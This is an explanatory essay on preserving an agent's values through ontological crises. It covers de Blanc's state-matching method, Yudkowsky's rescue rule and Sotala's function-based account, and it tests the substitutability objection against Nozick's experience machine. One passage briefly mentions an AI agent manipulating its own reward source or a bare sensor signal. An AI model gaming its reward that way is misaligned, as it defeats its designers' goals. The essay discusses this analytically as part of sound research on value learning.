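# The substitutability objection to preserving values by their function, and the experience machine

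## What does it mean to preserve a value by its function?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is any person or machine that acts to achieve a goal. To act, an agent needs a picture of the world, and the things and properties in that picture make up its *ontology*, or world model. A small child's ontology includes people, toys and bedtimes, and a chemist's also includes molecules. An agent's goals refer to things in its ontology. For example, someone can want her friends to be happy only if her ontology includes friends and happiness.

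An agent's world model changes as it learns, and the new model may no longer contain the terms that define the agent's goal. This is called an *ontological crisis*. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of a machine that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic and may disappear from its description of the world. It might now predict its thermometer better than before and still have no way to rank one outcome above another. In a simpler example from *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a goal that scores 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise is useless to a machine whose learned model contains nothing that corresponds to "John Smith". *Embedded Agency*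 (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they model, treats ontological crises as part of the wider problem of translating between models that don't match.

One remedy is to work out what the missing thing did and value whatever does that now. This is *function-based preservation*. What a valued thing did, for the agent or in the world, is its *role*, and anything that does it is a *filler* of that role. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind make the same distinction. They hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a state counts as pain because of what it does in the mind that has it, whatever it is made of. The firing of certain nerve fibres might fill the role in humans, and something built on silicon could fill it in the encyclopedia's imaginary Martians.

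A *substitute* is any filler other than the original. The *substitutability objection* is that function-based preservation permits substitutes the agent would reject based on its original values. The remedy does work in some cases, and we need to understand how it works to judge the objection.

### Matching states by how they behave

De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory to state an agent's goal entirely in terms of its percepts, the readings from its sensors. Percepts stay the same whatever theory the agent holds about their causes, so such a goal would not need translating when the theory changes. But the people who build a machine want it to change something outside itself, and a reward signal only stands in for that change. So the goal has to refer to the world, and someone has to translate it when the agent's view of the world changes.

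He uses a simple kind of world model called a finite state model. The world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a sensor reading with probabilities that depend on the new state. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving between states, and a single matrix $A$ holds the probabilities of the readings. The agent keeps the same body throughout, so the old and new models share the same actions and readings, but they need not share anything else.

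The designer has written a utility function $U$, which gives each state of the old model $O_0$ a number, higher for better. The agent now believes the new model $O_1$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from the new states back to the old ones, rather than writing a second utility function. Each new state takes the utility of the old state it corresponds to, so the translated utility function is $U \circ \phi$. The map can be probabilistic. If it sends a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, the new state gets the average of the two utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

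Everything then depends on the choice of $\phi$. De Blanc requires that only the structure of the two models should matter, not the labels on their states. If the models are identical except for their labels, $\phi$ should pair each state with its copy, and if they are nearly identical, it should approximately do so. To make this precise, he adds a map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ though it need not be a true inverse, and compares the models' predictions. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back, the result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold with the models swapped, and both models should predict the same sensor readings.

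His measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two agree, and it grows when $q$ gives little probability to something that $p$ makes likely. De Blanc adds up the divergences over the columns of the matrices and picks the two maps that make the total as small as possible:

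$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

(The formula as printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two terms for sensor readings, which leaves matrices of the wrong sizes to multiply. The version here follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it stays put if it walks into an end, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so that square has utility 1 and the others have 0. Then it learns that there are five squares. De Blanc ran a search that starts from random maps between the two corridors and keeps making small improvements. In the best of ten runs, the map sends the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of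 the old one, the second square to the second, and the fourth to the third. It splits the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third (0.503 and 0.496). The right end of the longer corridor therefore gets utility 1 and the other four squares get 0, as most people would expect.

The translation loses something at the middle square. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square a utility of about 0.5, a half-preference that the agent never had. De Blanc remarks that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. This is right for the two ends but overstates it for the middle square, which by his figures comes back as itself only about 28 per cent of the time.

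The right end gets its utility from how it behaves, not from what its floor is made of. An agent there stays in place if it steps right, and sees the right-hand wall if it looks. This makes the procedure function-based, in a rather narrow sense, because it depends only on what the agent's own actions bring about and what its own sensors register. If two states match in both respects, the procedure has no basis for treating them differently.

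De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would be too slow for large models. He also leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors are replaced, or when the models are continuous. He ends by noting that humans go through ontological crises too, and that it would help to know how they manage. Later work has made progress on when translation is possible, and *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a concept in one model has a counterpart in another.

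### What heat turned out to be

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses warmth as an example in his advice to humans. Suppose people valued warmth in the world for its own sake, just as they want their friends to be happy and would not settle for a false belief that they are. Physicists then establish that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the jostling of particles. Some people might despair and say that the universe contains no real heat, only particles that make us feel heat that isn't there. Others might say that the warm water still contains heat, and that heat consists of jostling particles.

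Yudkowsky sides with the people who keep their heat. His rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, then Y by default takes over the place that X held among the agent's values. This is *composition-based rescue*. (His own word for that place is "role", which can mislead: he means heat's standing in the utility function, and nothing about what heat does.)

The argument for the rule is that the despair rests on a hidden premise. Physics has shown only that heat has parts, not that "there is no such thing as heat". To despair at this, one must also assume that only things without parts can be valuable, and no experiment could support that value judgement. Yudkowsky concedes that consistency does not settle the matter, since a person who had stopped caring about warmth altogether would be consistent, and so would one who had transferred that concern to kinetic energy. He is appealing to someone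 who is still confused and could adopt either view. One of his suggestions is to imagine having grown up knowing what heat is, with nobody around to say that it was upsetting.

The rule is not enough on its own when what people valued as one thing turns out to be several physically different things. If people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth, for example, they could go on valuing both after discovering the difference, or change their minds about one of them. The rule also cannot be applied when the supposed object never existed, as with the caloric fluid that people once took heat to be, or a God in whom someone has stopped believing.

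When composition-based rescue applies, the agent keeps valuing the same thing under a new description. Bath water is as warm after we discover what heat is made of as it was before. Function-based preservation doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep valuing the same thing, because different things can have the same effect. Road salt melts ice, as heat does, so someone who preserved a love of heat by valuing whatever melts ice would have reason to be pleased by a salted road.

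### Concepts as tools

Kaj Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) develops a function-based account that he first proposed in 2015. It starts from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In this theory, the *reward* of a state is what the agent receives there, and its *value* is the reward that the agent can expect to collect from there onwards. A state with no reward of its own can have a high value because a rewarding state is one step away. To learn efficiently, an agent has to notice which situations are similar in value, and Sotala suggests that it uses concepts to do this.

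In a comment on TurnTrout's forum post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Sotala gives the example of a large pile of money that might lie fifty steps in front of you, behind you, to your left or to your right. These are four different states of the world, but in each you can get the money by taking a short walk, so it makes sense to classify them all as "within reach". Money on the moon and money at Alpha Centauri are both "out of reach", although the distance between them is vast. As evidence, Sotala points to DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari games. In the program's internal representation of *Space Invaders*, game positions that looked different but had similar value lay close together, and positions that looked alike but had different value lay further apart. The result is real, but it comes from one reward-driven learner and is weak evidence about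 human concepts in general. Sotala also says that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

On his account, human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and the person has come to value these concepts for their own sake. If that is right, it suggests responding to an ontological crisis by identifying what the old concept was for and forming a new one that serves that purpose as well as possible in the new ontology.

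To preserve a value by its function, one has to know what the old concept was for. Economists usually describe a preference by recording that someone chooses A over B, without recording why. Sotala objects that when circumstances change, a record of past choices does not show how to extend them to a choice that nobody had imagined.

Sotala also raises a difficulty for his own view. People come to care for their own sake about things that were once merely useful to them. A child who shares her toys because her parents praise her for it will usually keep sharing after the praise stops. Saying that she shares for praise would then get her values wrong, so anyone who uses the method has to be able to tell intrinsic values from instrumental ones. In the forum comment, Sotala wonders whether people ever internalize such values completely. An athlete may feel that sport is a fundamental part of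 who she is and still build a different identity in time after a disabling injury. He leaves the question open, though the answer determines which of a person's values the method may revise.

### Land ownership and aircraft

Sotala's historical example is the law of airspace. American law traditionally gave landowners the space above their land as well, to an indefinite height. This caused no trouble until aircraft arrived and, on a strict reading, every flight trespassed on every property beneath it. Sotala thinks that people had been reasoning about land in two dimensions and had left the height vague because it made no practical difference. When aircraft made the height matter, people used their other values to settle it. A plane that flies high enough does the owner no harm, and a pilot who needed permission from every owner along the route could not fly at all.

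The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Causby* (1946) fits his account better than his summary of the case suggests. The Causbys kept chickens on 2.8 acres outside Greensboro, North Carolina, about 2,200 feet from the end of a runway that American military planes began using in 1942. The approved glide path crossed their land at 83 feet, 67 feet above the house and 18 feet above the tallest tree. About 150 chickens flew into the walls in fright and died. The family slept badly, grew nervous and gave up the chicken business. When they claimed compensation, the government argued that the planes had a right to fly there and that landowners do not own air they have not built in or otherwise occupied.

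Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the majority, rejected the old doctrine that a landowner's property extended upward to the edge of the universe. It had "no place in the modern world", he wrote, since it would expose every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. Sotala quotes this passage. That reasoning alone would have defeated the Causbys' claim, but Douglas went on to consider why an owner needs any air at all. Without exclusive control of the "immediate reaches" above the ground, nobody could put up a building, plant a tree or even run a fence. The owner therefore keeps at least as much of the space as he can occupy or use in connection with the land, whether or not he has built there yet. Douglas compared the flights to an elevated railway at the same height, which would take something from the owner even if none of its supports stood on his land. According to Smithsonian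 Magazine, his colleagues had expected a narrower opinion.

On this view, the government owes compensation when flights are so low and so frequent that they directly and immediately interfere with the owner's enjoyment and use of the land. The Court declined to say how high the owner's airspace extends. It also sent the case back to the Court of Claims, which had put the loss at $2,000 without specifying what the government had taken, including the number and height of the flights, the type of plane, and whether the taking was permanent. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the owner had at most an ordinary claim over noise and glare and that Congress should make the adjustments air travel required.

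This is hard to fault as an example of preserving a value by its function. Owning the air had kept the land usable. The new rule protects that function and gives up the rest of the airspace, and it is difficult to name anything landowners had been doing with the rest. The Court even names the function in its test, with the words "enjoyment and use". Sotala's point about black boxes also holds up, because the statement that ownership extends upwards without limit doesn't, by itself, indicate where ownership should stop.

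This was an easy case, though, because hardly anyone wanted the upper air for its own sake. The role was also easy to observe. A judge could list the buildings, trees and fences, and an owner who had lost the use of his land could notice and sue. It also may not have been an ontological crisis. Landowners had always known that the world has a third dimension, and the old doctrine expressly covered it. De Blanc's machine loses atoms from its theory of the world, but the air over Greensboro was still there, and only what people could do in it had changed. The case is therefore good evidence that people can redraw a concept by its purpose when circumstances change, but weaker evidence that the same method works when their view of what exists changes.

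### What a thing did, and how it felt

Philosophers of biology dispute whether a thing's function depends on the past effects that explain why it is there or on what it is disposed to do now (*Teleological Notions in Biology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For values, a different ambiguity matters more. The function of a valued thing may be what it did in the world, such as leaving room for trees, or the feeling it produced in whoever valued it.

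TurnTrout pointed out a problem with Sotala's account. An agent in an ontological crisis is supposed to choose the new ontology that best fulfils its values, but to do that it needs to know what its values are, and the crisis seems to have left them undefined. Sotala replied that the real core values survive most such crises. He suspects that they are things like feeling loved rather than despised, or safe rather than threatened, and he writes that the target of the optimizing is "a feeling, not an external state".

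Sotala suggests that parts of the brain compute the feelings from patterns in sensory experience. These parts might start with something as simple as an infant's drive to make its caregivers smile, and build up to a sophisticated sense of being loved. He guesses that they are fairly well sealed off from the rest of what a person knows, since it would be dangerous to be able to talk yourself into feeling loved while everyone around you was planning to kill you. Learning a new theory of physics would therefore not change how they compute the feelings. On this account, people adopt ontologies to predict how to get more of the good feelings, and can switch ontologies without changing the feelings.

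This does answer TurnTrout, because it gives the agent something fixed against which to compare one ontology with another. But it is a conjecture in a forum comment, and Sotala hedges nearly every step. It is also a claim about what brains do, so even if it is true, it does not follow that a person should regard a value as preserved whenever the feeling is preserved.

The Causbys' case shows how much the two meanings can differ. In the world, the air above their land gave them room for a house, some trees and a working chicken farm. It also affected how they felt, by giving them quiet nights and a sense of safety. Earplugs and heavy curtains might have restored much of the quiet, but the chickens would still have flown into the walls.

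Yudkowsky's example rules out the reading in terms of feeling, since his imaginary people want the world itself to be warm. De Blanc rules it out for his machines by refusing to state their goals in terms of percepts. Sotala's position is less clear. In his 2016 paper, he builds human values out of past rewards and the feelings attached to them, but he also has a machine check its plans against the values a person already holds. The machine may not rewrite someone's brain to increase reward if doing so would be unacceptable by those values.

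## What does the substitutability objection claim?

Sotala needs his rule against rewriting people's brains because, if preserving a value only meant continuing to supply what the valued thing used to provide, altering the brain might be an excellent way to do it. The substitutability objection extends this worry to function-based preservation in general.

The objection has no single author. Its parts come from people who were writing about different problems, and together they make the following argument:

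1. An agent valued something, and its new ontology does not contain that thing as the agent had described it.
2. Function-based preservation values a state of the world according to how well something in it fills the old thing's role, and takes nothing else into account.
3. Some substitute fills the role at least as well as the original did.
4. By the values it held before the change, the agent would reject that substitute.
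5. Therefore, function-based preservation approves a substitute that the agent, by its original values, would reject.

Here, approving a substitute means ranking it at least as high as the original. Given this definition, the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny at least one premise.

Premise 1 describes de Blanc's ontological crisis. Premise 2 simplifies Sotala's proposal more than he would accept. He suggests that a machine unsure whether a situation is desirable could estimate how much reward a person would get from living in it. That is close to premise 2, but he also includes a check against the person's existing values.

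The best-known source for premise 3 is *The Experience Machine* by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), which describes a device that makes people think and feel that they are making a friend while they float in a tank. In 1989, Nozick added that the machine could even supply the feeling of being connected to reality. He also supports premise 4, because he thinks that people who enjoy being loved or admired want the love and admiration to be real. Arbital similarly remarks that nobody who wants happy friends would settle for a false belief that their friends are happy.

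### A formula for filling a role

Let $w$ be a state of the world as the new ontology describes it, and let $\phi(w)$ be a score for how well something in that state fills the role. (De Blanc's $\phi$ sends new states to old ones. This one sends states to scores.) The translated utility is

$$U^*(w)=g(\phi(w))$$

where $g$ is an increasing function, so that a higher score always means a higher utility. The formula is a way of writing down premise 2: nothing affects $U^*$ except through $\phi$.

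Suppose Ruth valued the letters her friend Tom sent her. Her new ontology includes messages, their sources and their effects on readers, but not friendship. She asks what Tom's letters did, and decides that they cheered her up and made her feel remembered. This effect is the letters' role, and one unit of it is as much as one letter used to provide.

Ruth has 100 units of resources to use on letters from Tom. Each real letter takes 20 units, because Tom is busy and a correspondence with him is hard to keep up. A simulated letter takes 1 unit and gives her the experience of opening an envelope and reading a letter from Tom when he has written nothing. It does as much for her as a real one.

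First, states with equal scores have equal value. If $\phi(w_1)=\phi(w_2)$, then $g(\phi(w_1))=g(\phi(w_2))$, however much the two states differ in other ways. A week in which Tom writes once scores 1, and so does a week in which Ruth reads one simulated letter and Tom never thinks of her. $U^*$ therefore ranks the two weeks equally.

The second result is that when resources are limited, the cheapest filler wins. If Ruth buys $a$ real letters and spends what is left on simulated ones, the number of units she gets is

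$$a+(100-20a)=100-19a$$

Each real letter she buys gives her 19 fewer units of the role than spending the same amount on simulated letters would, so she does best by buying no real ones. Spending everything on real letters gives her 5 units and spending everything on simulated ones gives her 100, and $g(100)$ is greater than $g(5)$ because $g$ is increasing.

The simulated letters would be the better purchase even if they weren't very good. If each did only a tenth as much for Ruth as one of Tom's, the hundred of them would still provide 10 units to the 5 from Tom's, and the two purchases would tie only if each did a twentieth as much. This assumes that the units add up, and many faint consolations may not amount to a substantial one.

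Even if Ruth tires of letters, so that $g$ rises more and more slowly, 100 units are still better than 5. If she instead wants only five letters' worth, $g$ stops increasing at that point. Both purchases then satisfy her, but five simulated letters cost only 5 and leave 95 for other things.

Third, the agent must strictly prefer a filler that scores above the original. If $\phi(w_2)>\phi(w_1)$, then $U^*(w_2)>U^*(w_1)$, regardless of price. Some of Tom's letters are dull, and he forgets birthdays. A simulated letter designed to please Ruth as much as possible might score 1.5, and the formula then implies that she should choose it over one of Tom's even if both were free.

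More exactly, the objection is that no increasing function of $\phi$ can reproduce Ruth's ranking if her original values place a letter from Tom above a simulated one that scores at least as high on $\phi$. The formula does not show that she ranks the letters this way. That is Premise 4, which needs separate evidence.

### A simulation in de Blanc's procedure

De Blanc matches states by their behaviour and does not score them for filling a role. He does not discuss simulations, but his criterion is precise enough to work out how it would apply to them.

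Suppose Ruth's old model has two states, "no letter" with a utility of 0 and "letter" with a utility of 1. Whatever she does, there is a 0.2 chance of a letter each day. In her new model, the chance is 0.1 for a real letter and 0.1 for a simulated one. She can perceive only whether there seems to be a letter.

We can match both kinds of letter to the old "letter" state and translate the old state back into each kind with probability 0.5. The two models then make identical predictions, and the total divergence is zero, its minimum. Any other matching gives a higher divergence, because a state in which Ruth seems to see a letter has to correspond to the old state in which she saw one. Both kinds of letter therefore get a utility of 1.

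So a simulation with the same transitions and observations as the original receives the same utility. But it is guaranteed full utility only if nothing Ruth can do would expose it. If she could take a train to Tom's house and ask him about his last letter, the real and simulated letters would lead to different conversations, and the procedure could use that difference to tell them apart. Nozick's machine comes close to meeting this condition by design, since people in the tank do not know that they are there.

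De Blanc's procedure limits the third result. Each new state's utility is an average of old utilities, so no simulation can score higher than the best state in the old model. A simulation could still score higher than real letters, because real letters may behave a little differently from the old model's predictions, while an engineer could build a simulation that matches those predictions exactly.

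De Blanc would presumably not welcome this, because one of his reasons for putting the designers' goal directly into the utility function was that an agent might manipulate an external system that gives it rewards.

### Lemonade, simulated letters and bare signals

Some substitutes are other things in the world that serve the same function. In an example from the article *normative extrapolated volition*, a friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think your friend would want it if they knew what was in there. This is a simple case of extrapolating someone's volition, which means working out what they would want with better information, more time to consider arguments, or more self-control. For Ruth, the equivalent might be a phone call from Tom or a letter from another friend.

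You would bring the lemonade partly because it does what orange juice does and partly because of what you know about your friend. If they wanted the juice for a recipe, lemonade might be useless, even though it quenches thirst just as well. So the example shows that a substitute can be welcome, but it is not a pure case of preserving a value by its function.

Simulated letters are a different kind of substitute because they replace a thing with an experience of it. It seems to Ruth that she is reading Tom's words, so the experience keeps the look of the letter and the feelings that go with it, but Tom has no part in it.

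A bare signal preserves even less. For example, an electrode might lift Ruth's mood without her seeming to read anything, or a counter of letters received might go up when nothing had arrived. De Blanc's procedure would normally exclude the electrode, because being cheered by a current does not look like reading a letter, but it would not protect a machine whose only sensor was the counter.

Which of these fill the role depends on how Ruth describes it. If the role is to cheer her up, they all could. If it is to give her the experience of hearing from Tom, the simulated letter fills it and a letter from another friend does not, even though she may well reject the simulated letter and might be glad of the friend's.

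### Permitting bad substitutes and favouring them

The weak form of the objection claims that function-based preservation permits bad substitutes. The first result is enough to establish this, given premises 3 and 4. If one simulated letter scores the same as one of Tom's, Ruth has no reason to refuse it or to prefer it. A small amendment would settle such ties by requiring her to choose the original unless something else scores higher.

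The strong form claims that an agent who follows the method will choose bad substitutes over the original. This requires the second or third result, so it depends on facts that the formula does not supply, namely that the bad substitute is cheaper for the same amount of the role or scores higher. Ruth's prices are invented, and if a simulated letter cost 30, she would keep buying Tom's just to save money. At the prices given, the amendment about ties does not help her, because she is choosing between 100 units and 5.

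There is some reason to expect the imitation to be cheaper. Tom has a job, moods and opinions of his own, which affect how often he writes but don't raise the score. Someone who builds a device only to fill the role can leave them out. This is at most a tendency, though, because a convincing imitation of a close friend might cost far more than a stamp, so the strong claim has to be argued case by case.

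### Replaceable friends

The objection is different from the view that some particular things are irreplaceable, though the two are easy to confuse. The blog post *equal vs identical value* (2009) explains that view by comparing tools with people. A builder who needs a hammer has a single reason to want one, and either of two equally useful hammers will satisfy it. The lives of Sally and Bob may be equally valuable, but each gives us a separate reason to care, so something of value is lost if Sally exists without Bob. The post concedes that there may be no better argument for this than an appeal to the intuition that replacing a person matters in a way that replacing a tool does not.

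Christopher Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004) opens with a $2.3 million research project in Texas to clone a dog named Missy. Her wealthy owners acknowledged that the clone would not be Missy, but they seemed to think it would be the next best thing because they could go on loving in it what they had loved in her. Anyone who believes that no other dog could make up for losing Missy considers her irreplaceable.

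The substitutability objection applies even if Ruth regards Tom as replaceable. She might lose touch with him, make a new friend, and be content with the new friend's letters in place of his, while still refusing simulated letters. She would then be accepting a replacement for Tom, at least as a correspondent, but rejecting a substitute that fills the role just as well as he did.

The Creativity Post's *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* cites another of Grau's examples, Jimi Hendrix's guitars. An admirer might care only about the one he played at Woodstock, or might value every guitar he played and be willing to exchange one for another. The second admirer accepts substitutes, but presumably not an identical guitar that Hendrix never touched, because she cares about the guitar's history. A role map that scored guitars by their looks and sound would leave out that history.

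The difference between the two views matters in an ontological crisis. If the original was irreplaceable and is gone, no filler could make up for its loss. Ruth would instead complain that only some fillers are acceptable and that the score doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

### When replacement is welcome

Defenders of function-based preservation can reply that people often welcome a replacement. The builder takes the other hammer, and the thirsty friend drinks the lemonade. Few landowners minded losing their rights to the air high above their land. A method that allowed no substitutes would be useless in the crises it is meant for, so the fact that it allows some is not in itself an objection.

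People can also welcome an experience as a substitute. Martin Krieger, in *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (1973), guessed that there was "very little wrong" with plastic trees, because they and similar substitutes could give most people the feeling that they were experiencing nature. Premise 4 would be false for someone who wanted only that feeling from a forest, since plastic trees would be a good substitute, but true for someone who wanted there to be a living forest.

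The objector therefore has to show that a particular substitute is unacceptable under a particular agent's original values for some reason other than that it performs its function badly. If simulated letters left Ruth feeling flat, $\phi$ would already give them a low score, and premise 3 would fail regardless of premise 4.

The objector must also show that the substitute fills the role as the agent would describe it. Ruth could say that the role of Tom's letters was to keep her in touch with Tom, which a simulated letter would not do at all. It is not enough for the objector to show that a substitute fits a careless description of the role.

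It is also hard to tell what someone's original values would reject, because those values may not cover a substitute that the old ontology could not describe. Ruth's case is easier than most, since she has always known the difference between a letter from Tom and a forgery. But to find out whether she would refuse the simulated letters, we would have to offer them to her and convince her that they would cheer her up just as much. If she turned them down, we would still need to know whether it was because Tom had not written them or because she was afraid the device would break.

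## What is the experience machine supposed to show?

Nozick's 1974 experience machine is an imaginary replacement for everything, whereas nobody can offer Ruth a perfect replacement even for Tom's letters. The machine can make you feel that you are writing a great novel or reading an interesting book. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out of the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. In the 1989 version, you enter for life.

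Nozick wants to know whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside, and he adds conditions to remove other reasons for refusing to plug in. Once inside, you forget that you chose the machine, so knowing that you did can't spoil the experience. You need not stay out to look after other people, because they can plug in too. A random device can supply surprises, and in Nozick's 1989 version, the machines come from friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy. You may feel some distress just before the switch, but that is little compared with a lifetime of bliss. Nozick asks whether a life in the machine would be the best life, or tied for the best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

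Nozick thinks we would refuse, and in 1974 he gave three reasons. First, we want to do certain things as well as experience doing them, and sometimes we want the experience only because we want to do the thing. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. Third, the machine confines us to a reality that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper. He says this last reason explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach a deeper reality.

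He then imagines machines that supply what the first one lacks. A *transformation machine* turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, provided that you remain yourself. Nozick is sure that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so being the right sort of person and having the right experiences cannot be enough. Since we may also want to make a difference to the world, he imagines a *result machine*, which produces any result you would have produced and adds your contribution to any joint effort. Nozick doesn't examine it in detail. He finds it disturbing that these machines live our lives for us, and suggests that we may want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

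The passage is four paragraphs long and comes from a discussion of how people may treat animals. Nozick argues that until we know what matters to people besides experience, we cannot assume that only an animal's experiences limit what we may do to it. Fred Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, compares the passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it.

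### Theories that count only experience

Most readers have taken the experience machine as an argument against *mental-state theories*, which hold that how well a life goes for someone depends only on their experiences. Lorenzo Buscicchi's survey of the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Nobel Prize. On a mental-state theory, winning one can improve your life, but only through its effects on your mind, such as the pleasure it causes.

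The best-known of these theories is hedonism about well-being, according to which only pleasure is good for a person in itself. Other mental-state theories count more than pleasure. According to one, your life goes better when you believe you are getting what you want, even if you are mistaken. Kraut (2024) argues that what makes a life go well is the feeling of loving and being loved, or a sense of accomplishment, rather than love and accomplishment themselves. The machine could supply all of these mental states. Hawkins (2016) observes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that many philosophers assume Nozick's case refutes every mental-state theory, though she thinks its implications are more complex.

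All these theories are about what is good for a person, which differs from what the person wants. Sotala suggests that people really want certain feelings, and he could be right even if every mental-state theory were false.

### From refusing to well-being

The argument that most readers take from Nozick has four steps:

1. If someone offered people the machine on Nozick's terms, they would refuse.
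2. So they care about something besides their experiences.
3. So something besides experience is good for them.
4. So mental-state theories are false.

Experimenters have challenged step 1 by showing that people's answers depend heavily on how the offer is worded. Other critics accept that people would refuse but deny that this establishes step 2, because people might refuse out of concern for their experiences. The philosopher L. W. Sumner lists possible fears, including power failures, sadistic operators and an invasion by fundamentalist zealots. Nozick tells us to assume the machine is safe, but Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, points out that our intuitions do not always respond to such instructions. She suggests describing in concrete detail why the usual risks would not apply, and thinks the machine may then repel us less.

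In *The Experience Machine* (2016), Ben Bramble reviews the recent criticisms and, according to Buscicchi, adds one about survival. The machine might have to replace your consciousness with someone else's to make its world convincing, and refusing to plug in would then be self-preservation. Buscicchi answers that Nozick's description implies that you survive. That seems the right reading of the case, though Nozick invited the worry by calling plugging in "a kind of suicide".

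Matthew Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, accepts step 2 but denies that step 3 follows. He thinks the gap is easy to miss because "matters" has two senses. If it matters to me whether it rains today, I have hopes that depend on the weather. If I say that philosophy is all that matters in life, I may mean that nothing else makes a life good. Nozick's case shows that we care about reality, but a critic of hedonism needs the further claim that it makes our lives better for us. Jason Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being*, also questions whether our deepest commitments show what our well-being consists in.

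Silverstein considers several ways to close the gap. Well-being can't simply be getting what we want, because people often get what they want and are no better off. Nor can we rely on the desires that nearly everyone shares, since nearly everyone wants to be rich and some people live well without money. But wealth is only a means to other things, so perhaps we should look at what nearly everyone wants for its own sake. As a counterexample, Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost the whole world crave them. People want smoking for its own sake, get no pleasure from it, and refuse a cure that would let them pursue happiness, yet it is hard to believe that smoking is good for them.

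The example shows that a nearly universal desire can be a bad guide to well-being, but not that the desire for real friends is a bad guide. We distrust the smokers' craving because a chemical produced it and because it is ruining their lives. To discredit the desire for real friends in the same way, a critic would have to find something comparably wrong with wanting one's friends to exist.

Even if the refusal reveals a value, that value may not concern well-being. Someone might think life in the tank is ugly, or unworthy of a human being, and still accept that it goes well for the person in it. The philosopher James Griffin says he prefers reality because his life would be better for him. Silverstein replies that Griffin gives no argument for this, and that it is hard to tell which kind of value an intuition reflects.

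In a talk, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out a better version of the argument for defenders of Nozick, which treats steps 2 and 3 as inferences to the best explanation. The best explanation of people's refusal is that reality matters to them for its own sake, and the best explanation of that is that reality is good for them. This is closer to Nozick's 1989 view that we desire contact with reality because it is important, not the other way around. A critic of this version has to offer a better explanation, and can't just point out that step 3 does not strictly follow.

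### If friendship is only an experience

Suppose Ruth preserves the value of friendship by its function, and decides that friendship's role was to give her the experience of having friends. The machine fills that role perfectly, and may do so better than her real friends, since she can choose companions who never forget a birthday. Its score $\phi$ is at least as high as theirs, so by the formula for $U^*$ she should value the machine at least as much as them. If she understands the offer and still refuses, she probably described the role wrongly.

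This argument needs only step 2, because the substitutability objection makes no claim about what is good for the agent. Ruth may value Tom's friendship partly for Tom's sake. So the gap Silverstein finds between caring and well-being is a serious problem for Nozick's argument against hedonism but does not affect the objection. Sumner's fears and Bramble's worry about survival are more damaging to the objection, because if Ruth refuses only from fear that the machine will break, her refusal is no evidence of what friendship was for.

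Ruth could try to correct her description by saying that friendship also made her a kinder person, but a transformation machine could do that too. She might then add that her friends got something from it, but a result machine could send Tom letters as good as any she would have written. He would be just as pleased to get them, though she would not have written to him. Nozick asks whether it is misguided to keep looking for further "functions beyond the competence of machines". If Ruth wants to be Tom's friend herself, a machine that takes her place does not give her what she wants, however good a friend it is to him.

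### How we might have come to care about reality

Silverstein thinks he can explain the refusal better than Nozick does. His explanation begins with a theory of desire from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. When something makes us happy, we come to want it, and in time we want it for its own sake. A student might take up philosophy because she enjoys it and keep going, at least for a while, after it stops making her happy. Similarly, Sotala's child goes on sharing her toys after the praise stops.

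Silverstein adds the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to get it. Experience therefore weakens the desire to pursue happiness alone and strengthens desires for things that do make people happy, such as friendship and autonomy. Similarly, people repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering, and so become attached to reality. They would then refuse the machine even if happiness were the only thing good for them.

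Silverstein concludes from this that the refusal is no evidence against hedonism. He also thinks we should expect our intuitions to fail here, because we became attached to reality in a world where losing touch with it hurts, and in the machine it wouldn't. In his view, the horror we feel shows that our intuitions are working normally, even though our lives would be better for us if we plugged in. His strongest claim is that the history of our desires supports hedonism. He writes that all our desires point towards happiness, most plausibly because nothing else is good for us in itself.

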